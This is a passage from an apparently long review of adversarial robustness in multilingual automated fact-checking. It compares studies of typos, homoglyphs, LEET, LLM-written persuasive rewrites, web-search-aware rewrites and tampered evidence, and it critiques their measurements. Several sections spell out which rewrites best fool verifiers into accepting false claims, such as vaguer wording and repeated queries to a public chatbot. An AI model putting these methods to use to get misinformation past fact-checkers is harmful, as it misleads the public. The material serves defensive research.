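| Word order scrambled | 20.9 | 12.4 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| LEET | 42.3 / 45.4 | 19.2 / 26.2 | 32.1 / 40.8 | 15.6 / 20.0 |

Before any edits, BERT scored 10 points higher than Mistral with six examples, but even the mildest edits eliminated that lead. Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that BERT is less robust than Mistral and Gemma but more robust than Llama.

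Some of BERT's losses probably have little to do with the edits. Four different changes (contractions, expansions, numbers and synonyms) each lowered its score by between 12.2 and 12.7 points, and each lowered Llama's by about 10. Writing "2" as "two" can't affect a claim that contains no number, so each edited set may contain only the claims that the edit could change. The scores before and after would then cover different claims. The similar losses could also come from processing applied to every edited claim, since some printed examples have gained spaces around punctuation or lost their capital letters. If about 12 points of BERT's loss come from a shared cause like this, a typing error lowers its score by only about 7 points, close to Mistral's loss.

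The worked examples raised Mistral's accuracy on unedited claims by 11 points but didn't make it more robust to the harshest edits. Under heavy LEET, it scored 43.0% with examples and 46.6% without. Asking it to think step by step brought its accuracy on unedited claims to 81.1%, but heavy LEET still lowered its accuracy by 38.4 points. Gemma's results are harder to use because they conflict. Its overall accuracy is 77% without examples and 61% with them, but the version with examples does better in the breakdown by subgroup.

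Contractions, synonyms, grammatical errors and repeated words now lower Mistral's score by less than 5 points, and ordinary misspellings lower it by 4 to 9. Scrambled word order, heavy use of homoglyphs and LEET still do serious damage. In the printed examples, homoglyphs often changed a verdict from "supported" or "refuted" to "not enough information", the same direction as the errors on romanised health messages. A rumour edited this way would therefore be labelled "not enough information" more often than "supported".

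Retraining can reverse much of the accuracy loss. Adding edited claims to BERT's training data raised its accuracy under heavy LEET from 48.7% to 77.1% and lowered its accuracy on unedited claims by only about one percentage point. It did not help with swapped letters. Adding edited examples to Mistral's prompt helped against LEET but made the model worse on several milder edits.

### Persuasive wording does more damage than typos

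An attacker can also rewrite the whole claim in fluent English. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used the small model Qwen 2.5 7B to rewrite claims with propaganda techniques, such as slogans, appeals to patriotism and deliberate vagueness. They started with 23 techniques and kept the 15 that usually left the correct verdict unchanged.

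They fine-tuned three verifiers to label claims true or false. The table gives accuracy in % on FEVER, where guessing would score 50%.

| Claim | RoBERTa, no evidence | Llama 3 8B, no evidence | Mistral 7B, no evidence | RoBERTa, gold evidence | Llama 3 8B, gold evidence | Mistral 7B, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.4 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Neutral paraphrase | 75.7 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 86.7 | 87.6 |
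| Misspellings | 76.7 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 86.9 | 84.7 | 87.9 |
| Synonyms | 75.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Persuasive rewrite, random technique | 68.2 | 62.3 | 68.4 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Most damaging of 15 persuasive rewrites | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

With gold evidence, a neutral paraphrase lowered these verifiers' scores by only 3 to 4 points, compared with 12 and 16 for the 2019 rewording. The rewrites and labels differ, but English verifiers seem to have become much less sensitive to plain rewording.

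A single persuasive rewrite of a claim lowered scores by 14 to 18 points when verifiers had gold evidence. The attacker picked a persuasion technique at random and couldn't see the verifier's response. Without evidence, RoBERTa's score fell 13 points and Llama's fell 20.5, although the paper's text reports a maximum loss of 13. Losses were mostly smaller on FEVEROUS, a dataset of longer claims with more evidence per claim, including tables.

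Fine-tuning doesn't explain the weakness, because Llama 3 8B also showed it when Leite and colleagues prompted the model without training it on either dataset. With gold evidence on FEVER, a random persuasive rewrite lowered its accuracy from 89.3% to 77.1%, a slightly smaller drop than the fine-tuned version's.

With gold evidence, most of the errors caused by rewriting were on true claims. On FEVER, a random rewrite made RoBERTa reject 39% of the true claims it had judged correctly, but accept only 7% of the false ones. Someone spreading a false rumour would therefore usually fail to fool the verifier with a single rewrite. The verifier had no "not enough information" label, so it may have answered "false" when a rewrite added an opinion to a true claim and the evidence didn't cover that opinion.

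Making a false claim vaguer was the most effective way to get it accepted. This worked on 38% of FEVER claims and 15% of FEVEROUS claims, even with gold evidence. In one example, a claim that a plover's eggs incubate for 50 days was rewritten to say "approximately one and a half months". According to the evidence, it is about 30 days, so both versions are false, but the rewrite contains no exact number to compare. Insults and changes of subject worked at most 4% of the time.

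Vague wording also makes evidence harder to retrieve. On FEVER, it reduced the share of relevant pages ranked in the top five by 53 percentage points for BM25 and 42 for an embedding model. A system that must retrieve its own evidence could therefore do worse than these tests with gold evidence suggest.

### Fifteen attempts instead of one

The last row of the table describes a much stronger attacker. For each claim, this attacker tries all 15 persuasive rewrites, sees the probability of being true that the verifier assigns to each, and keeps the one that moves the verifier furthest towards the wrong answer. The verifier fails on a claim if any of the 15 rewrites makes it answer wrongly.

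A fairly robust verifier can score poorly when each claim is attacked many times. If it misjudged 5% of rewrites and its errors were independent, it would judge all 15 rewrites correctly for only 46% of claims (0.95¹⁵). The verifiers with gold evidence misjudged about 24% of random rewrites, so they would score 2% (0.76¹⁵) if their errors were independent. They actually scored 13% to 16%, presumably because some claims are easy to judge in any wording.

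The other edits had only one attempt per claim, so the last row doesn't show that persuasion is more dangerous than, say, 15 different misspellings. The results for random rewrites are a better basis for that comparison.

The figure that matters in practice depends on who can use the verifier. A newsroom that runs one privately faces something closer to the single blind attempt. A public fact-checking chatbot helps attackers much more, because they can submit one version after another until it labels a false claim true, even if they can't see its probabilities.

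### Attacks on verifiers that search the web

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker between these extremes. The attacker can't experiment on the target, so it tests its rewrites on a different model with web search. GPT-4o rewrites each claim over several rounds, using that model's verdicts and explanations to revise the wording. The rewrites fall into three broad types: wording that makes useful search results harder to find, sentences that are harder to reason about, and indirect references that turn one lookup into several.

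The researchers then gave the rewrites to three fact-checking systems, HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME, which search the open web. They used 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, about half true and half false. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Claim | HiSS | LEMMA | DEFAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.5 | 66.1 | 78.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 70.1 | 59.1 | 73.1 |
| Homoglyphs | 69.1 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
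| Spelling by sound | 73.4 | 57.5 | 71.9 |
| LEET | not reported | 55.2 | 70.6 |
| DECEIVE-AFC rewrite | 61.9 | 51.1 | 53.7 |

The rewrites lowered scores by 15 to 25 points, while the edits to spelling and characters lowered them by 4 to 11. LEMMA and DEFAME ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. Web search therefore didn't protect these systems against careful rewording, even by an attacker who had never used them.

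LEET lowered DEFAME's score by only 8 points, far less than it lowered Mistral's in FactEval. The comparison is rough because the claims and systems differ, but heavy LEET may be a weakness mainly of small models. HiSS has no score because it refused to judge many of the LEET claims, a sensible response to text that people also struggle to read.

The practice model's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 57.4%, a larger drop than any target's. Ou and colleagues note that it often did well on the original claims because it found published fact-checks of them. Some of the drop may therefore have happened because the new wording kept the model from finding those fact-checks, rather than because it reasoned worse. New rumours have no published fact-checks, so the attack might reduce accuracy less on them, though the verifier would probably start from a lower score.

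### When the rewrite changes the claim

An edit tests a verifier only if the researcher knows the correct verdict on the edited claim. Thorne and Vlachos's negations reverse the verdict predictably. Most other attacks have to leave it unchanged, because otherwise a verifier can lose points for answering correctly. Liu and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it preserves the verdict.

One of the examples in FactEval fails this condition. Swapping letters turned "1997" into "1979" in a true claim about the year *No Way Out* came out. Llama and Gemma changed their verdicts from "supported" to "refuted". The new verdicts are correct for the altered date, but the test counts both as errors. Scrambling the word order could also change a claim's meaning by reversing who did what.

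Language models make such mistakes more often, and the mistakes are harder to spot because the rewrites are fluent. In an example from *AtomEval* (Cen, 2026), Mistral 7B rewrote a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010 and changed the date to 2007, which is correct. A verifier that accepted the new date would therefore have been right.

Cen had language models rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five ways, then used the rewrites to attack a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B that had judged all the originals correctly. To check the rewrites, AtomEval splits each claim into a subject, relation, object and any further detail, such as a date, and compares these parts before and after rewriting. The table averages the results over the five kinds of rewrite.

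| Model that rewrote the claims | Attacks that changed the verdict | Attacks that also passed the check | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 5.2% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 20.6% | 42% |

The check changes which attacker looks most dangerous, from Mistral to Qwen. GPT-4's successful attacks were the most likely to pass the check, but few of its attacks fooled the verifier.

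AtomEval's check is probably too lenient. It rejects a rewrite when exactly one of the four parts has changed, so a rewrite that changes two can escape this rule. It then subtracts penalties from a score of 1, but the penalty for losing every fact in the original is only 0.3. Qwen's rewrites that left out information succeeded 55.5% of the time before the check and 52.0% after it. The second figure is surprisingly high, because removing the false detail is an easy way to make a claim true. In a separate sample, human annotators judged 217 of 420 rewrites (52%) invalid, but this rate isn't directly comparable with the table because the sample includes rewrites that may not have fooled any verifier.

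Cen's standard is in one respect stricter than a test of accuracy requires. If a rewrite changed the film's date from 2010 to 2012, the correct verdict would still be "refuted", and a verifier that accepted the rewritten claim would still be wrong. But the rewrite would have introduced a new falsehood, so the error wouldn't show that rewording alone had caused the wrong verdict.

Checking the meaning of rewritten claims during an attack also affects how many succeed. With this check on, Ou and colleagues flipped 42.1% of verdicts, and the success rate after a final check of meaning was 36.6%. With it off, 43.3% of verdicts flipped, but the success rate after the final check was 23.1%. The final check was looser than the one used during rewriting. It required only that the new claim not contradict the old one, with people reviewing doubtful cases, so some rewrites that were merely vaguer than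 the original may have passed.

An annotator for the persuasion study read 450 rewrites that used the 15 retained techniques. The correct verdict stayed the same in 90.2% of them, became unclear in 8.2% and reversed in 1.6%. If the same proportions hold for FEVER, and the verifiers with gold evidence misjudged every rewrite whose correct verdict became unclear or reversed, the valid rewrites would still have lowered their scores by about 6 to 10 points. The verifiers are therefore vulnerable to a single persuasive rewrite, though perhaps only half as much as it first appears.

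The result for the stronger attacker is less reliable. If faulty rewrites are spread evenly across claims, about 79% of claims have at least one among their 15 versions. An attacker who always picks the most damaging version will tend to pick a faulty one, so some of the drop to between 13% and 16% probably comes from rewrites that changed the correct verdict or made it unclear.

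## Attacks and damaged evidence in other languages

Very few researchers have compared how much the same attack harms a verifier's performance in English and in another language. The most direct attempt damages the evidence but not the claim, and its reported results don't support the conclusion drawn from them.

### Extra attack loss

The comparison needs one more measure:

Extra attack loss = attack loss in the other language − attack loss in English

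A positive figure means that the attack does more harm in the other language. The losses can be in points, or each can be a share of the accuracy the verifier had to begin with:

Share lost = attack loss / accuracy before the attack

The two versions can give conflicting results. Verifier A, one of the two invented verifiers in the opening section, has an extra attack loss of zero points in Swahili, but it lost 25% of its accuracy there and only 18% in English. Verifier B loses more in Swahili by both versions, with an extra attack loss of 20 points and 42% of its accuracy lost, compared with 18% in English.

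A low starting score limits both attack loss and extra attack loss when they are measured in points, because a verifier can't lose more points than it started with. If a verifier is right on 18% of Romanian claims and loses 63 points to an attack in English, its extra attack loss in Romanian can be at most 18 − 63 = −45 points. Using the share of correct verdicts lost avoids this limit, but that share becomes erratic when few verdicts were correct at the start, so studies should report both measures.

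### Damaged evidence in four languages

Shah tested the EuroVerdict claims in English, German, Greek and Romanian under attack, using four methods to damage the fact-checking articles that served as gold evidence.

| Damage | What happens to the article |
|---|---|
| Random drop | Some sentences disappear, chosen at random |
| Targeted drop | The sentences most similar to the claim disappear |
| Misleading edit | Details change in the sentences most similar to the claim |
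| Replacement mix | Unrelated sentences in the same language replace some of the originals |

Each kind came in a lighter version, which affected 40% of the sentences concerned, and a heavier one, which affected 70%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B judged the claims with every version. Misleading edits generally did the most harm and replacement the least. The table shows Llama's losses under both versions of the misleading edit as a share of its starting accuracy, which was 80.0% in English and 70.5% in German.

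| Misleading edit | English, after | German, after | English loss | German loss | Extra attack loss, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter | 22.1% | 30.5% | 57.9 points (72% of its accuracy) | 40.0 points (57%) | −17.9 points |
| Heavier | 16.8% | 24.2% | 63.2 points (79%) | 46.3 points (66%) | −16.8 points |

English lost more on both measures. With 190 claims per language, chance could shift a difference like this by roughly 10 points either way, so the difference is probably not negative just by chance.

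Shah nevertheless concludes that losses grow as a language's resources shrink, and that the gap between high- and low-resource languages widens under heavier damage. But Llama's gaps between English and both Romanian and Greek can't have widened under misleading edits. With undamaged evidence, Llama scored 62 points higher in English than in Romanian and 55 points higher than in Greek. After the heavier edit it scored 16.8% in English, so neither gap could exceed 17 points even if the other language's score fell to zero. Its German score went from below its English score to above it.

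Under the lighter targeted drop, Llama lost 46 correct verdicts in English. Again, it could not have lost as many in Romanian, where it had only 34 correct verdicts to begin with. In Greek it had 47, so it would have had to lose all of them to lose more than it did in English.

The conclusion could still hold in a weaker form. If the heavier edit left Llama with no more than 7 of those 34 correct verdicts in Romanian, or no more than 9 of the 47 in Greek, Llama would have lost a larger share of its accuracy in that language than in English. Random drops and replacements are milder, so they leave more room for a gap to widen. Qwen is the better model for this comparison because it started much higher than Llama in Greek and Romanian. But Shah's text gives accuracies on damaged evidence only for Llama in English and German. The Greek, Romanian and Qwen results appear only in charts, some of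 them in the appendix. Shah has released the evidence and code, so other researchers could calculate the losses that the text doesn't report.

With undamaged evidence, Qwen scored higher in German (63.7%) than in English (58.4%), so its results also don't fit a steady decline from English downwards. Shah nevertheless writes that both models did best in English.

### Uncertainty about what the scores count

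The German result also has a weakness, because Llama's scores don't fit Shah's statement that only refuted claims counted. Both before and after the evidence was damaged, the scores correspond to whole numbers of claims only out of 190. Llama's German score fell from 134 correct verdicts to 46, and the first figure exceeds the 109 German claims labelled "refuted".

One explanation is that Shah scored each claim against its own label. The remaining 81 German claims are labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". If damaged evidence pushed Llama from "refuted" towards "not enough evidence", it would start getting the refuted claims wrong but many of the others right. Only nine English claims could offset those errors in this way.

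On that reading, the totals barely narrow down the loss on refuted German claims. Llama must have lost between 78% and 85% of its correct verdicts on refuted English claims under the heavier edit, but the same calculation for German gives a range of 13% to 100%. Shah reports, without giving figures, that accuracy also declined on the other labels, which suggests that correct verdicts on those labels did little to keep the totals up.

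The other explanation is that every "refuted" answer was counted as correct, whatever the claim's label. At least 25 of the 134 German verdicts counted as correct for Llama would then have been wrong, and an edit that removed them would have improved the model's results. Under either explanation, the comparison is too weak to show that German protects a verifier.

### When following the evidence counts as an error

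Suppose someone alters a health authority's page to say that hot salt water cures dengue. A verifier that has only this page and answers "supported" has read it correctly. It could detect the falsehood only by using contrary knowledge from its training or by comparing the page with another source. A verifier that can barely read the page is harder to mislead, so Llama's large loss in English may partly reflect how well it reads English.

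Other tests reward a model for following changed evidence, which lowers its accuracy in Shah's test. VitaminC, an English dataset, pairs a claim with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after an editor revised a fact, and the correct verdict depends on the version. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested Qwen3-8B on 5,227 such pairs in which only a number differed. Without further training, the model judged both versions correctly in 84% of the pairs.

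The grades for Llama's explanations fit this account. The graders assessed how well an explanation used the evidence supplied, not whether the evidence was true. Under the heavier misleading edit, Llama's English accuracy fell by 79% of its starting value, but the average grade DeepSeek R1 gave its explanations fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. Shah suggests that automated graders may underestimate the damage. Many of the explanations may also have been faithful to false evidence.

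These grades are the best support for Shah's conclusion about low-resource languages. Shah graded 60 of Llama's answers by hand, 15 per language, before seeing the two models' grades for them. The table shows the average grade with undamaged evidence and with the heavier misleading edit.

| Language | Shah | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.7 → 13.3 | 19.3 → 15.8 | 18.8 → 14.7 |
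| German | 17.5 → 15.1 | 18.1 → 13.5 | 17.8 → 14.0 |
| Greek | 15.5 → 10.7 | 15.3 → 11.0 | 16.1 → 11.1 |
| Romanian | 12.4 → 7.6 | 13.8 → 7.7 | 13.0 → 7.3 |

All three graders lowered their grades more in Romanian than in English, by an extra 0.4 points for Shah, 1.6 for GPT-4.1 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. The lowest possible grade is 5, so the Romanian grades also had less room to fall. But 15 answers per language is a very small sample, and three of the five criteria concern political, social and linguistic bias, which have little to do with resisting a false detail.

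### Changed numbers and negation in English and Spanish

Aarnes and Setty come closest to testing one attack on claims in two languages. They edited the numbers in English claims and in Spanish ones from the 2025 CheckThat! Lab, but left the gold evidence unchanged. The six types of edit were writing digits as words, inserting "about", turning an exact number into a range, substituting a random number, negating the value, and replacing the digits with "#" signs.

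Some of the edits keep a true claim true, such as writing "3.5%" in words, while others make it false, such as changing "3.5%" to "six percent". A verifier that matches the claim's general wording to the evidence will miss the edits that make it false. The table gives Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy before and after fine-tuning on a mixture of original and edited English claims.

| Edited claims | English, before | English, after | Spanish, before | Spanish, after |
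|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claims that stay true | 84.9 | 91.4 | 79.0 | 79.6 |
| True claims made false, all edits | 62.8 | 97.7 | 73.7 | 97.1 |
| True claims made false, negation only | 27.3 | 98.1 | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| False claims that stay false | 94.8 | 98.1 | 97.4 | 98.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the model correctly rejected 129 of the 717 altered Spanish claims, or 18%. For 542 of the claims, it returned no verdict in the required format. Aarnes and Setty left those answers out, so their figure is 74% of the remaining 175. By that figure, the model seems to have caught more of the altered claims in Spanish than in English, which would mean a negative extra attack loss, as in Shah's German results. But the figure leaves out most of the Spanish claims, and the English claims are different ones.

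The negation result is based on even fewer answers. Its score of 35.29% would fit 6 correct answers out of 17, or 12 out of 34. The English test had only 52 negated true claims.

The edit that hides digits also distorts the averages. Aarnes and Setty label a claim such as "unemployment fell to ###" false, though a fact-checker would more naturally call it uncheckable. The untuned model rejected only 9% of these claims in English. Without them, its English average would be about 77%, higher than the Spanish average of 73.7%, which still includes such claims. The model must have handled them far better in Spanish, because fine-tuning raised its score by no more than 25 points on every Spanish edit except negation. English may therefore look weaker than Spanish only because of this one questionable edit.

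Negation itself was a serious problem in both languages, and using larger commercial models did not solve it. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 39% of the negated English claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 54%. Neither model was tested in Spanish.

The fine-tuning result is more useful to people who build verifiers. The training data contained no Spanish, yet the tuned model rejected 97% of the altered Spanish claims and gave a readable answer for all of them. A defence learned in English can work in another well-resourced language. It is unknown whether it would also work in Wolof, which the model handles much less well.

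The protection also did not extend to altered evidence. On the VitaminC pairs, where the number changes in the evidence, the tuned model judged both versions correctly 54% of the time, down from 84%. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million, apparently because the numbers were close. Training on both kinds of change raised the score to 97%, so a developer who wants protection against both false claims and altered evidence needs examples of each.

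Attackers can also alter numbers in ways that English tests would miss. Spanish often uses a decimal comma, and South Asian languages use lakhs and crores, so an edit that looks trivial in one language can change a value a hundredfold in another.

### Chinese claims and Bangla sentences

An attack on Chinese fact-checking exploits a different weakness, the tendency to guess a verdict from the claim's wording. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers write new claim-evidence pairs that reverse the facts of the original pair but keep the relationship between claim and evidence. Each claim is then matched with both pieces of evidence, so that one supports it, the other refutes it, and its wording no longer predicts the verdict.

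The accuracy of a Chinese model fine-tuned for the task fell 28.9 points, from 86.7% to 57.8%, on pairs that GPT-4 had written in this way. In English, pairs written by people lowered accuracy by more than 20 points, to below 60%. The models, datasets and writers all differ, so the two losses can't be compared directly, but they suggest that Chinese verifiers, like English ones, guess from wording.

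The most detailed results on rewriting attacks in a language with fewer resources concern sentiment. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) attacked five models that label Bangla texts positive, negative or neutral. They used three attacks of their own: paraphrasing a sentence, translating it into English and back, and swapping important words. They also ran TextFooler and BAE, two established attacks that replace individual words.

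The attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that an attack flips. It is close to the share lost, except that it ignores wrong answers that become right. The table gives this rate in %, averaged over four datasets, for models already trained on attacked sentences.

| Model | Paraphrase | Translation and back | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRIL (Indian languages) | 9.2 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 40.2 |
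| XLM-R (100 languages) | 15.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 50.5 |
| BanglaBERT | 16.3 | 23.4 | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| IndicBERTv2 (Indian languages) | 16.7 | 21.9 | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| BanglishBERT | 18.9 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 64.2 |

The two models built for Bangla were no safer than the multilingual ones, and BanglishBERT was the easiest to fool. Ahmed and colleagues attribute MuRIL's lead to its broader vocabulary but did not test that explanation. Attacks succeeded less often against models trained on all the attacks together than against models trained on paraphrases or back-translations alone. The gains were modest, with the BAE attack's success rate falling only from 56.2% to 51.7%. The same tests on models without this training were still under way, so the total benefit of the defence is unknown.

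These rates can't be carried over to claim verification, because a sentence can keep its sentiment while its facts change. In one of the paper's examples, the attack replaces the subject "we" with "one person", which hardly affects whether a sentence is positive but could make a claim false. The results do show that Bangla models are vulnerable, but Ahmed and colleagues had no English comparison, so it's unclear whether Bangla makes them more vulnerable.

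### Checking that an attack keeps the meaning

Ahmed and colleagues used an automatic similarity score, without human annotators, to confirm that attacked sentences kept their meaning. A 2024 competition showed that such scores can fail badly on factual claims, even in English.

*The CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* covered 15 languages across its six tasks, including code-mixed Hindi and English, but its robustness task used English models and English fact-checking data. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues) reports that six teams tried to change the output of three classifiers with small edits to the text. The classifiers were already old designs at the time, so the scoring method matters more today than the exact success rates.

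The organisers scored attacks by multiplying three numbers: whether the classifier's answer changed, how similar the meaning was according to an automatic metric, and how similar the letters were. They then had people read 100 of each team's successful attacks on the fact-checking data. The table gives the results for the classifier that was hardest to fool, a RoBERTa model trained to resist attacks. The last column is the product of the two before it, a rough estimate of how often a team changed the verdict without changing the meaning.

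| Team | Automatic meaning score | Verdicts changed | Successful attacks that kept the meaning | Changed verdict, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 0.78 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 0.75 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 0.89 | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 0.68 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 0.82 | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.84 | 100% | 7% | 7% |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the overall automatic ranking, but about nine in ten of their successful attacks on factual claims altered the meaning or produced nonsense. Both teams replaced whole words, including dates and places. SINAI and MMU_NLP finished last in that ranking, yet readers accepted almost all of their edits, which mostly swapped characters for lookalikes.

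The automatic metric gave TextTrojaners 0.84 and SINAI 0.89, even though their attacks kept the meaning 7% and 99% of the time, respectively. There is little reason to expect such metrics to work better in languages with less text to train them on. Any measurement of extra attack loss therefore needs native speakers to check the edits. Otherwise, a larger loss in Bangla might only mean that the tool used to rewrite the claims makes more mistakes in Bangla.

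### False headlines inside translation requests

Changing a claim's language can also be a form of attack. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) placed false headlines inside requests to translate a text into English. GPT-4o-mini expanded each headline into a few lines, then translated the result into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. They report that their system of several cooperating language-model programs detected more than 95% of the false items in every language.

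That figure measures matching against known false headlines, not claim verification. The system stores 5,000 headlines that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated false. It finds the stored headline most similar to the incoming text, and Llama 3.1 8B decides whether the two are about the same thing. The false items in the test came from the same 5,000 headlines, so every one had a match in the list. A new rumour would have no match, and the system would let it through.

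The system matched headlines well across languages. With the main embedding model, it detected 99.8% of the false headlines when the researchers asked about them directly in English. In translation requests, it detected between 95.2% (Hindi) and 97.9% (Spanish), a drop of 2 to 5 points. Some of that drop may come from the extra lines GPT-4o-mini wrote, since the English headlines in the direct questions were not expanded.

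The system also flagged 6.5% to 12.8% of the true items in the translation requests as false. On an ordinary website, these errors could outnumber the correct flags. If 50 of 1,000 Hindi posts repeated headlines on the list, the system would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 120 of the other 950.

Aldahoul and Zaki contrast this with Llama on its own, which detected 0% of the false French items. That test counted a falsehood as detected only if Llama refused to translate it. Llama translated every text, as instructed, so the result doesn't show whether it could recognize the false ones. When they asked it directly about the original English headlines, it identified 53% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones.

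### The missing comparison

No published test appears to make the same edit to the same claims in English and another language, then report a verifier's accuracy before and after the edit in both. This applies to negation, paraphrase, misspellings and persuasive rewrites. Shah comes closest for damaged evidence, and Aarnes and Setty for edited claims, but both studies use different claims in each language.

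Much of the material for such a test already exists. *XFEVER* has the same claims and evidence in six languages, and the health half of AfrIFact has them in English and ten African languages. Native speakers would need to write the edits, because a translated edit may not work the same way. English negates "cures" with separate words ("does not cure"), while Swahili changes the verb itself, from "huponya" to "hakuponyi". A verifier that has learned to look for the word "not" could fail in Swahili for a reason no English test would reveal. Other speakers should then confirm the correct verdict for each edited claim without seeing the original.

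The test would also need more claims than Shah used. With 190 per language, an attack would have to cause about 10 points more loss in one language than in the other to stand out from chance. With the 698 claims per language in AfrIFact's health test, that difference would fall to about 5 points, or somewhat less if the same claims tend to fail in both languages. The results should also count unanswered claims separately, since the verifier left three-quarters of the altered Spanish claims unanswered.

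## Fact-checking tools and chatbots in use

Most of the experiments so far tested one step of fact-checking, often with a small model and evidence chosen in advance. A product has to do every step, in whatever language the user writes. Evidence about how well products do this comes from companies that test their own systems and from journalists who question chatbots and grade the answers.

### How Factiverse checks a text

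*Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) describes the working system of Factiverse, a company that makes fact-checking tools. Amatya and Setty probably work for Factiverse, since they call its app "our internal fact-checking app" and withhold their training data as confidential.

The system has three stages:

1. **Claim detection.** A small open model, Gemma 4, rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name. A fine-tuned version of XLM-R then decides whether the sentence is worth checking.
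2. **Evidence retrieval.** Gemma turns the claim into questions and sends them to Google, DuckDuckGo, Wikipedia, Semantic Scholar and Factiverse's archive of fact-checks. The system drops sites known for misinformation, and another fine-tuned XLM-R picks out the relevant passages.
3. **Verdict.** A fine-tuned model called mmBERT, with 278 million parameters, labels each passage as supporting the claim, refuting it or mixed. The system combines these labels into a verdict, and a language model writes the explanation.

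Factiverse intends the verdicts to help human fact-checkers, not replace them. The paper tests each stage separately and doesn't report the accuracy of the final verdicts, so it doesn't show how often mistakes in early stages cause errors in later ones.

### Small fine-tuned models against GPT-5.2 and Claude

Most academic tests of multilingual claim verification use models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Amatya and Setty compared their much smaller models with Qwen3-8B and two large commercial models that were recent at the time, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

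The claim detection data consisted of English sentences translated into 114 languages with Google's translation service. The test of the verdict stage used 300 claim-passage pairs in each of 28 languages, divided equally among the three labels. The table gives macro-F1 as a percentage.

| Model | Claim detection, English | Claim detection, average | Passage labels, English | Passage labels, average |
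|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factiverse | 90.5 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9 | 74.9 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5 | 47.4 | 61.6 | 60.2 |

Factiverse's models led in English on both claim detection and passage labels. On average, Claude led on claim detection and GPT-5.2 on passage labels, although the differences between Factiverse, GPT-5.2 and Claude on the second task could be due to chance.

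In this table, the fine-tuned models' scores drop the most outside English, although the paper describes these models as more stable across languages. Their scores were on average 18 points lower than in English on both tasks, while GPT-5.2's score for passage labels was only 2.5 points lower. GPT-5.2 and Claude also scored much higher than the fine-tuned model in Amharic, Akan and Hindi. GPT-5.2 was also nearly as accurate on Amharic health claims as on English ones in AfrIFact.

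The English column is less reliable than the averages because it seems to come from the sample used to measure speed, which had 100 items per task. The column gives GPT-5.2 a score of 61.8% on English claim detection, but the paper reports 85% elsewhere, so the two figures can't come from the same test. In those other results, GPT-5.2 falls to 42% in Nepali, while the fine-tuned model stays between 65% and 85%. If those results are right, the fine-tuned model is steadier at claim detection.

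Factiverse also had an advantage in English that has little to do with language. Deciding whether a sentence is worth checking takes some editorial judgement, and Factiverse's model had learned from 84,312 labelled examples, including some from Factiverse's own system, while the other models had only a short definition and two examples.

Factiverse's best claim detection result is its micro-F1 of 79.3%, which here equals accuracy. But 84% of the sentences in the validation data were worth checking. If the test data had the same mix, a program that flagged every sentence would have been more accurate.

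Retrieval scores were also close, with an F1 of 82.2% for Factiverse's model and 81.8% for the best competitor, an embedding model from Perplexity. The reported recall and precision fit a test with only 105 relevant passages. If that is the number, Factiverse's model found 99 of them and wrongly accepted 37 others, while Perplexity's found 83 and wrongly accepted 15. Accepting more irrelevant passages to miss fewer relevant ones suits a system that checks each passage again at the next stage. The paper doesn't break these results down by language.

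Amatya and Setty also read roughly 200 disagreements per task. On claim detection, about 7% of GPT-5.2's answers and 11% of Claude's were not the plain "yes" or "no" that the prompt required. A classifier can't make this mistake because it can only choose between fixed labels. When the researchers removed phrases such as "mostly true" from the evidence, the language models' accuracy on passage labels fell by 4 to 6 points. The models had partly copied the fact-checker's conclusion, which they couldn't do with a new rumour.

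### The price of a verdict

The fine-tuned models are far cheaper and faster. These figures are for labelling one passage.

| Model | Typical time | Cost per 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Factiverse | 3.7 milliseconds | $0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B, on the same hardware | 136 milliseconds | $0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 seconds | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 seconds | $5.40 |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Factiverse's model processed 16 passages at a time while the others processed one, and the times for GPT-5.2 and Claude include network delay. The $0.008 cost is based on the Factiverse model's top speed on an expensive graphics card, so a newsroom whose card sat idle most of the day would pay more per passage.

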